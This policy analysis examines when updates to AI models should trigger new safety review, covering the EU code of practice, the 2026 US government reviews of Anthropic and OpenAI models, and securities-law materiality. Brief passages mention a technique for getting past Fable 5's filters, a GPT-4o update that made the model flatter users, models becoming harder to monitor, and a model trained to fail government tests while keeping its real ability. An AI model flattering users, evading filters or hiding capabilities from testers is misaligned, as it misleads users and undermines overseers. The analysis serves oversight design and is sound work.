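The last of these could be the most useful, because the company must commit in advance. Tern's makers might write that their case fails if any version scores above 40% on a particular virology test. An update that scored 43% would then need a new report, whatever its makers thought of it. But they could also choose conditions that no update would ever meet, so how useful this is depends largely on whether the AI Office objects to weak conditions.

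If a company's deliberate change to a model triggers a new assessment, the company must finish the assessment and update the report before releasing the change. The code is stricter here than SB 53, which lets a company publish the report at the same time as the model and doesn't itself require a new assessment. The code also calls for companies to update the reports for their most capable models every six months. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework repeats this duty and its exceptions almost exactly.

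The chapter covers models rather than the products around them, but its triggers include new tools and new uses, so it would catch some product changes that a compute threshold would miss. A company can use one document for both the code and California's law. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, draws on both in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer.

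### "Similarly safe or safer"

The code allows a company to do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier model, which serves as the reference version. The company must normally have fully assessed the earlier model's risks, found them acceptable and reported on them. It must also know enough about how that model works to make a fair comparison.

The new model must pass the comparison separately for each systemic risk. Its scores on relevant quick benchmarks can't exceed the reference model's by more than a negligible amount. The company must also have no reason to expect a materially different route to harm, and must know of no difference in design, behaviour, tools or safeguards that would foreseeably increase the risk.

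A model that passes is exempt from some of the code's requirements. The company doesn't have to publish summaries of its framework and model report, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. It also doesn't need independent outside evaluators, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

The code's comparison with a reference model is a much better test than asking whether a model is at the frontier. For GPT-4.1, OpenAI would have needed a reference model that it had already assessed and reported on, so the unreleased o3 would probably not have counted. GPT-4o might have qualified, but GPT-4.1 was so much better at fixing software that it could well have failed a comparison on cybersecurity. The code also covers the case of Tern Mini, a free model slightly less capable than Tern, which is sold only to vetted companies.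 Tern Mini would pass on benchmarks, but its users are not vetted, and losing that safeguard should disqualify it.

The weak point is that the company makes the comparison itself, using quick tests and the differences it knows about. A fine-tune that made a model broadly misaligned could pass if nobody tested for misalignment.

### Approval and disclosure

None of these laws requires government approval before a release. The closest thing is the code's requirement that the company itself find the risks acceptable before it goes ahead.

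| Duty or power | Trigger | Who applies the trigger | Is approval needed before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 report; RAISE Act report from 2027 | A new or "substantially modified" frontier model | The developer | No, only publication |
| EU notification | Training compute above 10²⁵, reached or expected | The developer | No, only notice to the Commission |
| EU model report, under the code | The case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds | The developer | Only the developer's own |
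| EU interim order | An urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the act | The Commission | No, but the Commission can keep the model off the market |

The interim order comes from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026. The regulation also allows the Commission to demand as much access to a model as the company's own employees have, including access to its weights, and to require the company to switch off logging so that the company can't watch the tests. But the Commission can use an interim order to stop an update only if it learns about the update in time and can already point to an apparent breach.

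### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models, order a company to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office expects to start with technical discussions with companies and to use its formal powers when those aren't enough.

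The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies whose models pose systemic risk received extra questions about their safety duties. The requests went to more than 30 companies, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026), and some concerned copyright rather than safety.

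On 11 September, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission would not comment on which versions of the models were available in the EU. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a company has changed a model enough to need a new report.

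By November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many safety incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. The Commission does not appear to have fined anyone or withdrawn a model by early December, which isn't surprising because it had gained the power to do so only four months earlier.

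The same newsletter describes an open letter from campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament, who want the Commission to do more than ask questions where necessary. They also want the EU to be able to check what companies report about training compute and test results, because the act's most demanding duties depend on those reports. This is true of the 10²⁵ threshold as well as the code's vaguer triggers, since the Commission normally learns a model's training compute from the company that trained it.

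## The United States government's review of frontier models in 2026

In June 2026 the US federal government, without passing a new law, came close to making companies wait for its approval before releasing a model. The state and EU laws do not require such approval. The government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models and persuaded OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. By August officials had also written a framework for examining future models before release, which they have kept private.

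### Executive Order 14409

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to set up a review process for AI models that are good at hacking. They include the Treasury and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence. The process has four steps:

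1. Officials develop classified tests of hacking ability and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who get the model before everyone else.

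The 30 days run before the release to trusted partners. The order doesn't limit how long the partners can have exclusive access to the model, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

For the NSA, this trigger is a bright-line threshold because its staff can compare a test result with a fixed level. Outsiders don't know the level, so for them the trigger is no easier to apply than a judgment standard. The NSA's director, a public official, classifies the models, which is better than leaving the choice to the teams that built them. But developers take part voluntarily, so the director may not see models they don't submit.

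The tests cover only hacking, so they would not cover a model that was excellent at designing biological viruses but poor at breaking into computers. The order covers new models and models under development, but does not mention updates to models already in use. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, adds that major developers might decline to take part and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks.

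Under a final clause, nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause applies only to section 3, and the order leaves intact any powers that officials have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two products it had built on the same model. The government did not publish the letter, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before it gave any foreign national access to either product. This applied worldwide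 and included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both products off for everyone.

The US government acted on new evidence about a safeguard. A US company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way around Fable 5's filters. Anthropic had not changed the model. The EU's code of practice also treats such evidence as a reason to reassess a model. A capability threshold checked only once, before release, would miss it. The US government had already helped test Fable 5's filters before launch.

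The two sides disagree about how serious the evidence was. Mayer Brown cites public reports that the method unlocked the ability to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The demonstration Anthropic had seen turned up a few minor flaws that were already known, and the company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any trick. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop almost all new releases.

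Anthropic may be right about the demonstration but wrong about the risk. The model behind Fable 5's filters is much better at hacking than its predecessors, so even a small gap in those filters could matter more than the same gap in GPT-5.5's. But nobody outside the government can check whether officials reasoned this way.

The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown found no earlier case in which the Commerce Department had treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as something it could control. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely is not an export, but in the letter it treated remote use of a model as one. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers.

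The restrictions ended in two stages. Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". The product with fewer filters therefore returned first, which makes sense if officials were mainly worried about who could use the model. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both products. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the disputed technique in over 99% of cases.

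Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026), in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, report that Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with officials on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic broke its commitments or "should circumstances change". The second condition is so broad that he could invoke it after almost any update, or without one.

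### GPT-5.6 and the "green light"

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when two White House offices asked it to limit the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. On 26 June OpenAI gave around 20 government-approved companies access to GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

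GPT-5.6 came in three versions. Sol was the most powerful, Terra balanced power with efficiency, and Luna was built to be fast and cheap. The limit applied to all three, although the concern was hacking and OpenAI's own assessment focused on Sol. Treating them as one release is reasonable if Luna is nearly as good at hacking as Sol. Otherwise, officials delayed a safer product along with a risky one. It is not publicly known whether they compared the versions.

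The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing group inside the Commerce Department, ran further tests while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", and OpenAI launched all three versions to the public two days later. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and the Treasury secretary, and said OpenAI had made many changes during the talks.

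A White House official rejected the phrase "green light", telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. This is probably accurate as a description of the law, and OpenAI could have ignored the request. It said openly that it did not want a staggered launch. But it had just seen the government force a competitor's models off the market, so ignoring the request would have been rash.

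The executive order's threshold was not used in either episode, because officials had until August to set it. The decisions to review GPT-5.6 and to end that review were not based on any published condition.

### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. It did not publish the text, although the order classifies only the tests and the threshold. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed which models it covers among the things the public did not know.

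Most of what is known comes from people briefed at the White House on 4 August. They told Axios (*Scoop*, August 2026) that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". If that account is right, officials must use their judgment on those two criteria as well as apply the NSA's secret threshold, so they could find that a model with a high score is not covered, or perhaps that one with a low score is.

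Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are almost ready for launch. This avoids a problem with some of OpenAI's own tests, which the company ran on a partly trained copy before training the model further. But it also means that a serious flaw may be found only after the company has planned its launch.

During the review, the models stay in high-security environments with detailed records of who uses them, and employees have limited access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes this to mean that a company's own staff might be unable to use the model freely for up to 30 days. That would be a significant restriction, because most of the triggers in company policies and state laws apply weakly, if at all, to models used only inside the company. Limiting access would also help ensure that the model sold is the one officials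 tested.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are exempt. The framework reportedly also states that nothing in it restricts them after release. The exemption has a practical basis, since a voluntary American process can't make Chinese companies such as DeepSeek or Alibaba submit their models. But it is backwards on safety grounds, because nobody can withdraw published weights as Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. The weeks before release are therefore the only time a review could prevent harm.

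Some open-weight developers are not pleased to be exempt. They told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval. A company could in theory avoid review by publishing its model's weights, but because the review is voluntary, it would have little reason to give away a valuable model.

### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by boards of directors (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on four deadlines.

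By 31 December each company must form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that standards for internal controls and board reviews will follow in January. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline.

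These deadlines establish who will check the models, but not which releases and updates the auditors will see. The powers of OpenAI's safety committee have the same gap. The January standards could close the gap for auditors by requiring each company to give its auditor a complete log of changes.

### Did later versions go back to the government?

By December, OpenAI and Anthropic had both replaced the models that worried officials in June. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September and published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), dated 9 November, presented the new versions as faster, cheaper upgrades. It is unclear whether the US government reviewed GPT-6.2 Astra or Fable 5.2 before release, or on what grounds it would have done so.

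GPT-6 Astra was an obvious candidate for review, since it was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for hacking. OpenAI delayed parts of the release and at first gave access to a limited set of organisations. In its September account of the preparations, OpenAI attributed these steps to its own safety framework and did not mention a government request. OpenAI had disclosed the request about GPT-5.6, so this omission is some evidence that officials made no similar request about Astra, but it doesn't rule out an undisclosed review. OpenAI also held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, which described the decision as the company's own.

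Officials may have had grounds for seeing the later versions. Anthropic's promises in June covered future models. The Congressional Research Service describes earlier agreements that gave a Commerce Department institute access to "major new models" from Anthropic and OpenAI, before and after their release. It is unclear which updates count as "major", and an upgrade from 5.1 to 5.2 might not.

A developer's cooperation on testing one version doesn't guarantee its cooperation on the next. The UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before launch, but Anthropic declined to let it test Mythos 5.1 before release. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, attributes this to people who spoke to the Financial Times.

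The threshold in the executive order doesn't solve this problem, because it doesn't compare a model with a reference version. Suppose the NSA covers any model that scores at least 60 on its test, and Tern scores 65. Officials review it. Tern's makers then release a cheaper version that scores 64, a routine update that scores 66 and a retrained model that scores 90. If every covered version needs review, officials must examine all three, including two that have hardly changed. If only the first version to reach the threshold needs review, they miss the jump to 90.

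Fully reviewing every version would be slow. Anthropic released versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 in about five months, and three full reviews would have taken up to 90 days of that. A second trigger for review would help, such as a ten-point rise in score since the last version officials reviewed. The NSA could run the same secret test and tell only the developer the result.

### Should the threshold be secret?

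Hacking tests measure the danger more directly than training compute does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports how often the company's models turned software flaws disclosed between June and August 2026 into working attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 5.5% of the time and Astra 39%. Officials who saw that increase would know Astra needed attention, however OpenAI had achieved it.

There is also a good argument for keeping the test questions secret. OpenAI built its newer test because it worried that the models had seen the flaws used in the public version, ExploitBench, during training. Astra scored 100% on the public test and Sol scored 78.5%. The newer flaws may be harder, but prior exposure could easily explain part of the gap between the two tests.

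That kind of exposure makes a model look more dangerous than it is. A developer trying to avoid review would want its model to look less dangerous, and could train it to fail questions like the government's while keeping its real ability intact. This is much harder if the developer doesn't know the questions.

Hiding the threshold is harder to justify than hiding the test questions. OpenAI publishes its definition of "Critical", which roughly describes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Nobody could reconstruct OpenAI's tests from that definition. The government could publish a similar description and still classify the questions. Developers could then stop just short of the threshold, but that would be a good outcome if their models really were weaker. Publishing the threshold might also help hostile governments work out what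 American officials can detect, so some details may be worth withholding.

Developers want to know early whether a model will be covered, and secrecy makes that harder. The order lets them ask, which helps companies that already deal with the White House. Axios reported that companies left out of the August meeting did not know even the unclassified parts of the framework. A small company could finish a model, learn that it was covered, and face a month's delay it had not planned for.

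The more serious worry is that officials could use the review selectively. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, points out that they could delay one company's model while letting a competitor's through, or choose a political ally as a "trusted partner". The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had designated the company a "supply-chain risk".

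None of this proves that the June letter was retaliation. OpenAI, which had no such quarrel with the Pentagon, faced restrictions two weeks later, and the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But because the threshold is secret and the letter is unpublished, even an honest administration cannot show that it treated the two companies alike. Publishing the names of covered models and the date of each decision would reveal very little about the tests. Members of Congress with security clearances could then check whether models with similar scores were treated similarly.

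Mayer Brown suggests that once officials have identified the technical features that concern them, the Commerce Department could instead publish an export control based on those features, so that every developer would know what to expect.

### The argument over licensing

The administration maintains that it has no licensing system. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that when the administration announced the September accord, the vice president praised its preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. On this view, voluntary testing finds dangers early without the delays of a formal permit, and thirteen days of limited access to GPT-5.6 is a small drawback.

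OpenAI and Anthropic both accept a federal role in reviewing models but dislike its current form. In a policy blueprint published in June, OpenAI argued that the government has classified intelligence and expertise in weapons and cybersecurity that no company can match. It objected to approving individual customers as a "long-term default" because this keeps good tools from people who defend computer systems. Anthropic went further and said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set by statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

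Critics on the right and left both call the review "de facto licensing", but they object to it for different reasons. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market research group, told Nolan that the result could be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than President Biden's policy, which Trump had repealed. Thierer objects to the government controlling releases at all, and to its doing so in secret. The Center for American Progress wants controls, but wants Congress to write them and the courts to review them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for enforceable federal rules, objected mainly to the secrecy, writing that a rulebook doesn't work if only tech companies know what's in it.

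The critics have the stronger argument. A voluntary system depends on companies being free to refuse, and the June letter made refusal look dangerous. The administration now has much of the power of a licensing system, but companies have few of the protections that such a system would give them, such as published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal.

### Bills in Congress

Several bills would write federal review into law, with different triggers. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require an evaluation of certain AI models before deployment, according to the Congressional Research Service. Deployment is also the trigger in California.

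The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access to items that its export rules already cover. Because the Act would apply to accessing a controlled item, it would settle one of the legal doubts about the June letter. The department would still have to decide which models to control, and whether Fable 5.2 is the same item as Fable 5.

Two proposals deal with frontier models more directly. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, outlines transparency rules, assessments and security testing for frontier models. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes the draft as bipartisan. Trahan is also a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, which would create a civilian-led federal framework. She argued that oversight belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned", not inside the national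 security apparatus.

A civilian agency would address many of the complaints about secrecy, but it would also need a defined trigger for review. OpenAI's dispute over GPT-4.1 was about whether the model counted as "frontier", so a bill that uses the term has to define it. The Center for American Progress also wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. That power would need a separate trigger based on evidence of danger, because Anthropic had released nothing new when the government acted on 12 June.

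## Materiality in securities law

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework and the EU's code of practice both call for a new assessment after a "material" change, but neither defines the word precisely. American securities law has used the same word for decades. Companies that sell shares to the public must not mislead investors about material facts, and because investors can sue, courts have had to explain what "material" means. In 1976 the Supreme Court adopted a standard that relies on judgment, and it has since twice refused to replace that standard with a bright-line threshold.

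### A merger vote and the "total mix"

In 1969 National Industries bought 34% of the voting shares of TSC Industries from TSC's founder and his family. National's nominees soon held five of the ten seats on TSC's board. That October the board approved a plan to sell all of TSC's assets to National in exchange for National shares and warrants (rights to buy shares later at a fixed price). The two companies sent TSC's shareholders a joint statement recommending the deal, and the shareholders approved it.

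Northway, one of those shareholders, sued because the statement did not mention that National's president chaired TSC's board, or that both companies had told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, that National "may be deemed" TSC's parent. An appeals court held that these omissions were material because a reasonable shareholder "might" have considered the facts important.

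In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a test that treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Court found this test too easy to meet and worried that managers who feared being sued would bury shareholders "in an avalanche of trivial information". Under the Court's own test, a missing fact is material only if there is a "substantial likelihood" that it would seem important to a reasonable shareholder who was choosing how to vote. The fact doesn't have to be one that would have changed the vote, but there must be a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have thought it significantly altered the "total mix" of information available.

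Northway's case looked weaker on this test, because how much a fact matters depends on what the reader already knows. The statement had prominently disclosed National's 34% stake, its five nominees and the jobs they held at National. A reader who knew all that would learn little more from being told which nominee chaired the board. The Court added that the statement would have been indisputably misleading if it had left out the stake and the nominees, even if National had never controlled TSC.

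The parties also disagreed about the price. The statement reported an investment bank's opinion that the deal was fair, partly because TSC's shareholders would receive a "substantial premium" over the market value of their shares. At the prices printed in the statement, they would exchange each common share, worth $13.25, for National securities worth $16.19, a premium of 22%. But the bank had valued National's warrants at $3.50 each, not at their market price of $5.25, and at that value the premium was 2%. National and TSC replied that TSC's shares had risen since the companies set the terms in early October. Measured from that date, the premium was 14% even with the warrants valued at $3.50. The Court left it to a trial to decide whether the difference was material. An AI company that can choose its reference version can similarly make a change look large or small.

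The Court also said that doubts about whether a fact was critical should be resolved in favour of shareholders, partly because managers control what the statement contains. That reasoning applies well to AI, because the team that built an update usually writes the description of it. Murati resolved doubt in a similar way when she sent OpenAI's disputed model to the joint safety board.

### Merger talks and the refusal of a bright line

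Basic Incorporated made heat-resistant materials for the steel industry. In September 1976 Combustion Engineering began talking to Basic's directors about a merger. Over the next two years Basic publicly denied three times that it was negotiating one. In December 1978 its board endorsed Combustion's offer of $46 a share. Investors who had sold their shares after the first denial sued, arguing that the false statements had kept the price down.

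In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), Basic argued that merger talks are immaterial until the companies agree in principle on price and structure. The U.S. Supreme Court considered three arguments for this rule and rejected them all.

One argument was that most early talks fail, so news of them would mislead investors. The Court quoted an appeals court's reply that this "assumes that investors are nitwits" who can't understand that a merger may fall through. Another was that negotiators need secrecy. The Court answered that secrecy may affect when a company has to disclose the talks, but not whether they matter to investors. The last argument was that managers would find a clear line easier to follow. The Court agreed, but did not think convenience was enough. A test that always relies on a single event is bound to cover too much or too little.

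The reply about secrecy also applies to AI companies. A team may have a good reason to want a quick review, or to keep a new model confidential while it waits, but neither reason makes the change less material.

The Court also rejected an appeals court's view that any talks become material once a company denies them. A false statement about a trivial fact doesn't make the fact important. Similarly, when Altman wrongly told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved several features of GPT-4, his mistake didn't make those features more dangerous, though it was a strong reason to check them.

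The Court replaced the bright line with a test that another court had used in 1968. For an event that may or may not happen, materiality depends on balancing "the indicated probability that the event will occur" against how much it would matter to the company. A small company that is bought out in a merger in effect ceases to exist, so talks about such a merger can be material early on, even though most such talks fail.

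The U.S. Supreme Court's opinion also explains how judges and juries should estimate a merger's likelihood and importance. Board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers and real negotiations between the companies' leaders suggest that a merger is likely. The size of the companies and the probable premium over the market price indicate how much it would matter. No single sign short of completing the deal is necessary or sufficient to make merger talks material.

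Almost a decade after the merger, the Court sent the case back to the lower courts without saying whether Basic's own talks had been material. The case illustrates Kaplow's point that a standard leaves the hard work until later.

### Lost smell and statistical significance

Matrixx Initiatives sold Zicam, a range of cold remedies. Its nasal products brought in 70% of its product revenues, according to Davis Polk's *Decision in Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano Rejects Bright-Line Rule*. The company received reports that some users had lost their sense of smell but did not tell investors. Shareholders sued after the suspected link became public.

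Matrixx argued that such reports could not be material until there were enough of them to show a "statistically significant" risk, meaning one that chance would be unlikely to explain. In The National Law Review's summary of the argument, the reports were until then only anecdotes about what might be a coincidence. A trial judge accepted this, but an appeals court reversed the ruling, according to The D&O Diary's *Supreme Court Rejects Statistical Significance Requirement for Securities Suit Materiality* (2011).

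The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the shareholders on 22 March 2011, according to SCOTUSblog's *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011). Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that the company's rule, which required statistical significance, would "artificially exclude" information that investors would consider significant, as quoted in *High Court Rejects "Statistical Significance" Materiality Argument* (2011) on Jim Hamilton's blog. Doctors and regulators often act on other kinds of evidence of what caused an injury, so reasonable investors may too. Courts must consider the "source, content, and context" of the reports, according to FaegreBD's *Supreme Court Decides Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano*. The ruling let the lawsuit go ahead, but it did not establish that Zicam damaged anyone's sense of smell, and it does not make every complaint material.

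Safety tests on AI models raise the same problem because the worst failures are rare. Suppose Tern's makers send 200 requests for help with nerve agents to the old version and 200 to the new one. The old version refuses them all, but the new version gives three usable recipes. If both versions were equally safe, all three failures would come from the new one by chance about one time in eight. The difference isn't statistically significant by the usual standard, which requires a probability of less than one in 20, but any competent reviewer would still want to see those three recipes.

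The source of a warning also matters. Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, although the measured results looked good. A rule that counted only statistically significant findings would have allowed OpenAI to ignore the testers' concerns.

### A judgment with a deadline

American public companies use Form 8-K to tell investors about important events between regular reports. RANE's *The Uncertain Future of the SEC's Cybersecurity Rules* lists changes of leadership, mergers and major reorganisations as typical reasons to file one. Listing such events leaves fairly little room for dispute, because people can usually agree on whether, for example, a company has replaced its chief executive.

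In July 2023 the SEC added an event to Form 8-K that is much harder to recognise, a "material" cybersecurity incident. Under the new Item 1.05, a company must decide without unreasonable delay whether an incident is material. Once it decides that one is, it has four business days to describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact, as Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident* explains. A company that doesn't yet know the impact has to file anyway and add the details later.

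The four days begin when the company makes its decision, so deciding slowly postpones the deadline. Anthropic's 30-day limit for publishing an analysis of a risky internal model has the same weakness. The SEC's ban on unreasonable delay helps, but someone also has to interpret "unreasonable."

Erik Gerding, who then led the SEC division that oversees company filings, wrote in *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents Determined To Be Material and Other Cybersecurity Incidents* (2024) that companies should look beyond their financial results when judging materiality. They should also consider their reputation, competitiveness, relations with customers and suppliers, and the chance of lawsuits or investigations. An attack that costs little to clean up can still be material if customers leave because of it. Similarly, an AI update can be material if it changes how the model treats a distressed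 user, even if every benchmark score stays the same.

Companies soon began reporting too much. *SEC Issues New Statement on Cybersecurity Incident Disclosure*, by Kajunski, Bruno and colleagues, describes an "initial flurry" of voluntary filings under Item 1.05. Some companies used the item even for incidents they had judged immaterial. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) suggests they may have done so because they feared being second-guessed.

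In May 2024 Gerding asked companies to report such incidents under Item 8.01 instead, a heading for other events. He said he valued voluntary reports but feared that investors would confuse trivial incidents with serious ones if they all appeared under one heading. His statement had no legal force, but companies began to use Item 8.01 more for minor incidents, according to Greenberg Traurig. ComplianceHub.Wiki's *SEC Cybersecurity Rules* counted 80 cybersecurity filings by 54 companies between December 2023 and early 2025, 26 of them under Item 1.05. The count can't show how many material incidents went unreported.

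This was a sensible fix, and an AI company could copy it. An engineer who is unsure about an update could log it for the safety team without having to claim that it is material. The committee's list would then contain only changes that somebody thought deserved its time.

The rule also had a side effect that its drafters almost certainly didn't want. According to Gerding (2024), in *Selective Disclosure of Information Regarding Cybersecurity Incidents*, some companies apparently believed that it barred them from telling business partners anything about an incident beyond what they had filed. A formal reporting duty can make people more cautious in ordinary conversation, which would be bad for a safety team that depends on engineers mentioning concerns early.

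### The campaign to repeal the cyber rule

Banking and finance groups petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to abolish Item 1.05, and repeated the request in April 2026. In SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), five trade associations argue that companies already have to disclose material information of every kind, so cybersecurity needs no special rule. They also want the SEC to drop the related Item 106, which requires companies to describe how they manage cyber risks. They say these descriptions have become similar, partly because companies copy one another, and that investors now learn very little from them.

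The associations have an interest in lighter duties, but the complaint about copying is plausible and easy to check by reading a few filings. Copying should concern California too, because SB 53 relies on each large AI developer to publish its own account of when a model is "substantially modified", and a handful of developers could easily settle on the same vague paragraph.

SIFMA and the other groups also object to how the SEC defines an incident. The definition covers "a series of related unauthorized occurrences", which makes it harder for a company to treat each small intrusion separately and call none of them material. The groups ask what "related" means. It could refer to attacks by one hacker or similar attacks by different people, and the rule sets no time limit. A rule against cumulative drift in AI models would raise the same questions if it counted only "related" updates. Comparing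 each version with the last one reviewed avoids these questions because it includes every change since that review, related or not.

In January 2026 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, ordered a review of Regulation S-K, the SEC's main set of disclosure requirements outside the financial statements. In *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, he cites the Supreme Court's warning about an avalanche of trivial information and says the regulation now makes companies disclose a great deal that is plainly immaterial. The Court was worried that a vague test with a low threshold would bury readers in information, whereas Atkins is worried that a long list of compulsory items does so.

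The SEC does not appear to have proposed changing Item 1.05 by early December 2026, so the rule remains in force. Lawyers were still preparing for the agency to scrutinise companies' statements about cybersecurity, according to Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins’ SEC* (2026).

### Why companies report too little or too much

The companies in the three Supreme Court cases were all accused of telling investors too little, while many companies told them too much under the cyber rule, probably because their incentives were different. Basic's denials protected a negotiation, and the reports about Zicam threatened the products that brought in most of Matrixx's revenue. A company that has already suffered a cyberattack often has less to lose by filing a form, and it may face a penalty if it doesn't.

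These cases suggest which way judgments of materiality are likely to lean, but they don't show how often companies get them wrong. Investors sue over omissions, and hardly anyone sues a company for disclosing too much, so court cases are bound to make companies look secretive. At an AI company, people who send an update to review delay its launch, while those who skip review usually face no consequences. Staff will therefore tend to judge their updates immaterial, often sincerely. To get the caution that companies showed under the cyber rule, an AI company would have to make referral quick and ensure that whoever misses a referral faces consequences.

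### The reasonable safety reviewer

The securities test can be adapted to AI by replacing the shareholder, who decides how to vote or whether to trade, with a safety reviewer, who decides whether to approve a release, delay it or attach conditions. A change is then material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable safety reviewer would consider it important in making that decision.

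Under this wording, a shareholder doesn't have to show that a missing fact would have changed the vote. If the same standard applied to AI releases, a product team couldn't defend a skipped review by arguing that the committee would have approved the release anyway.

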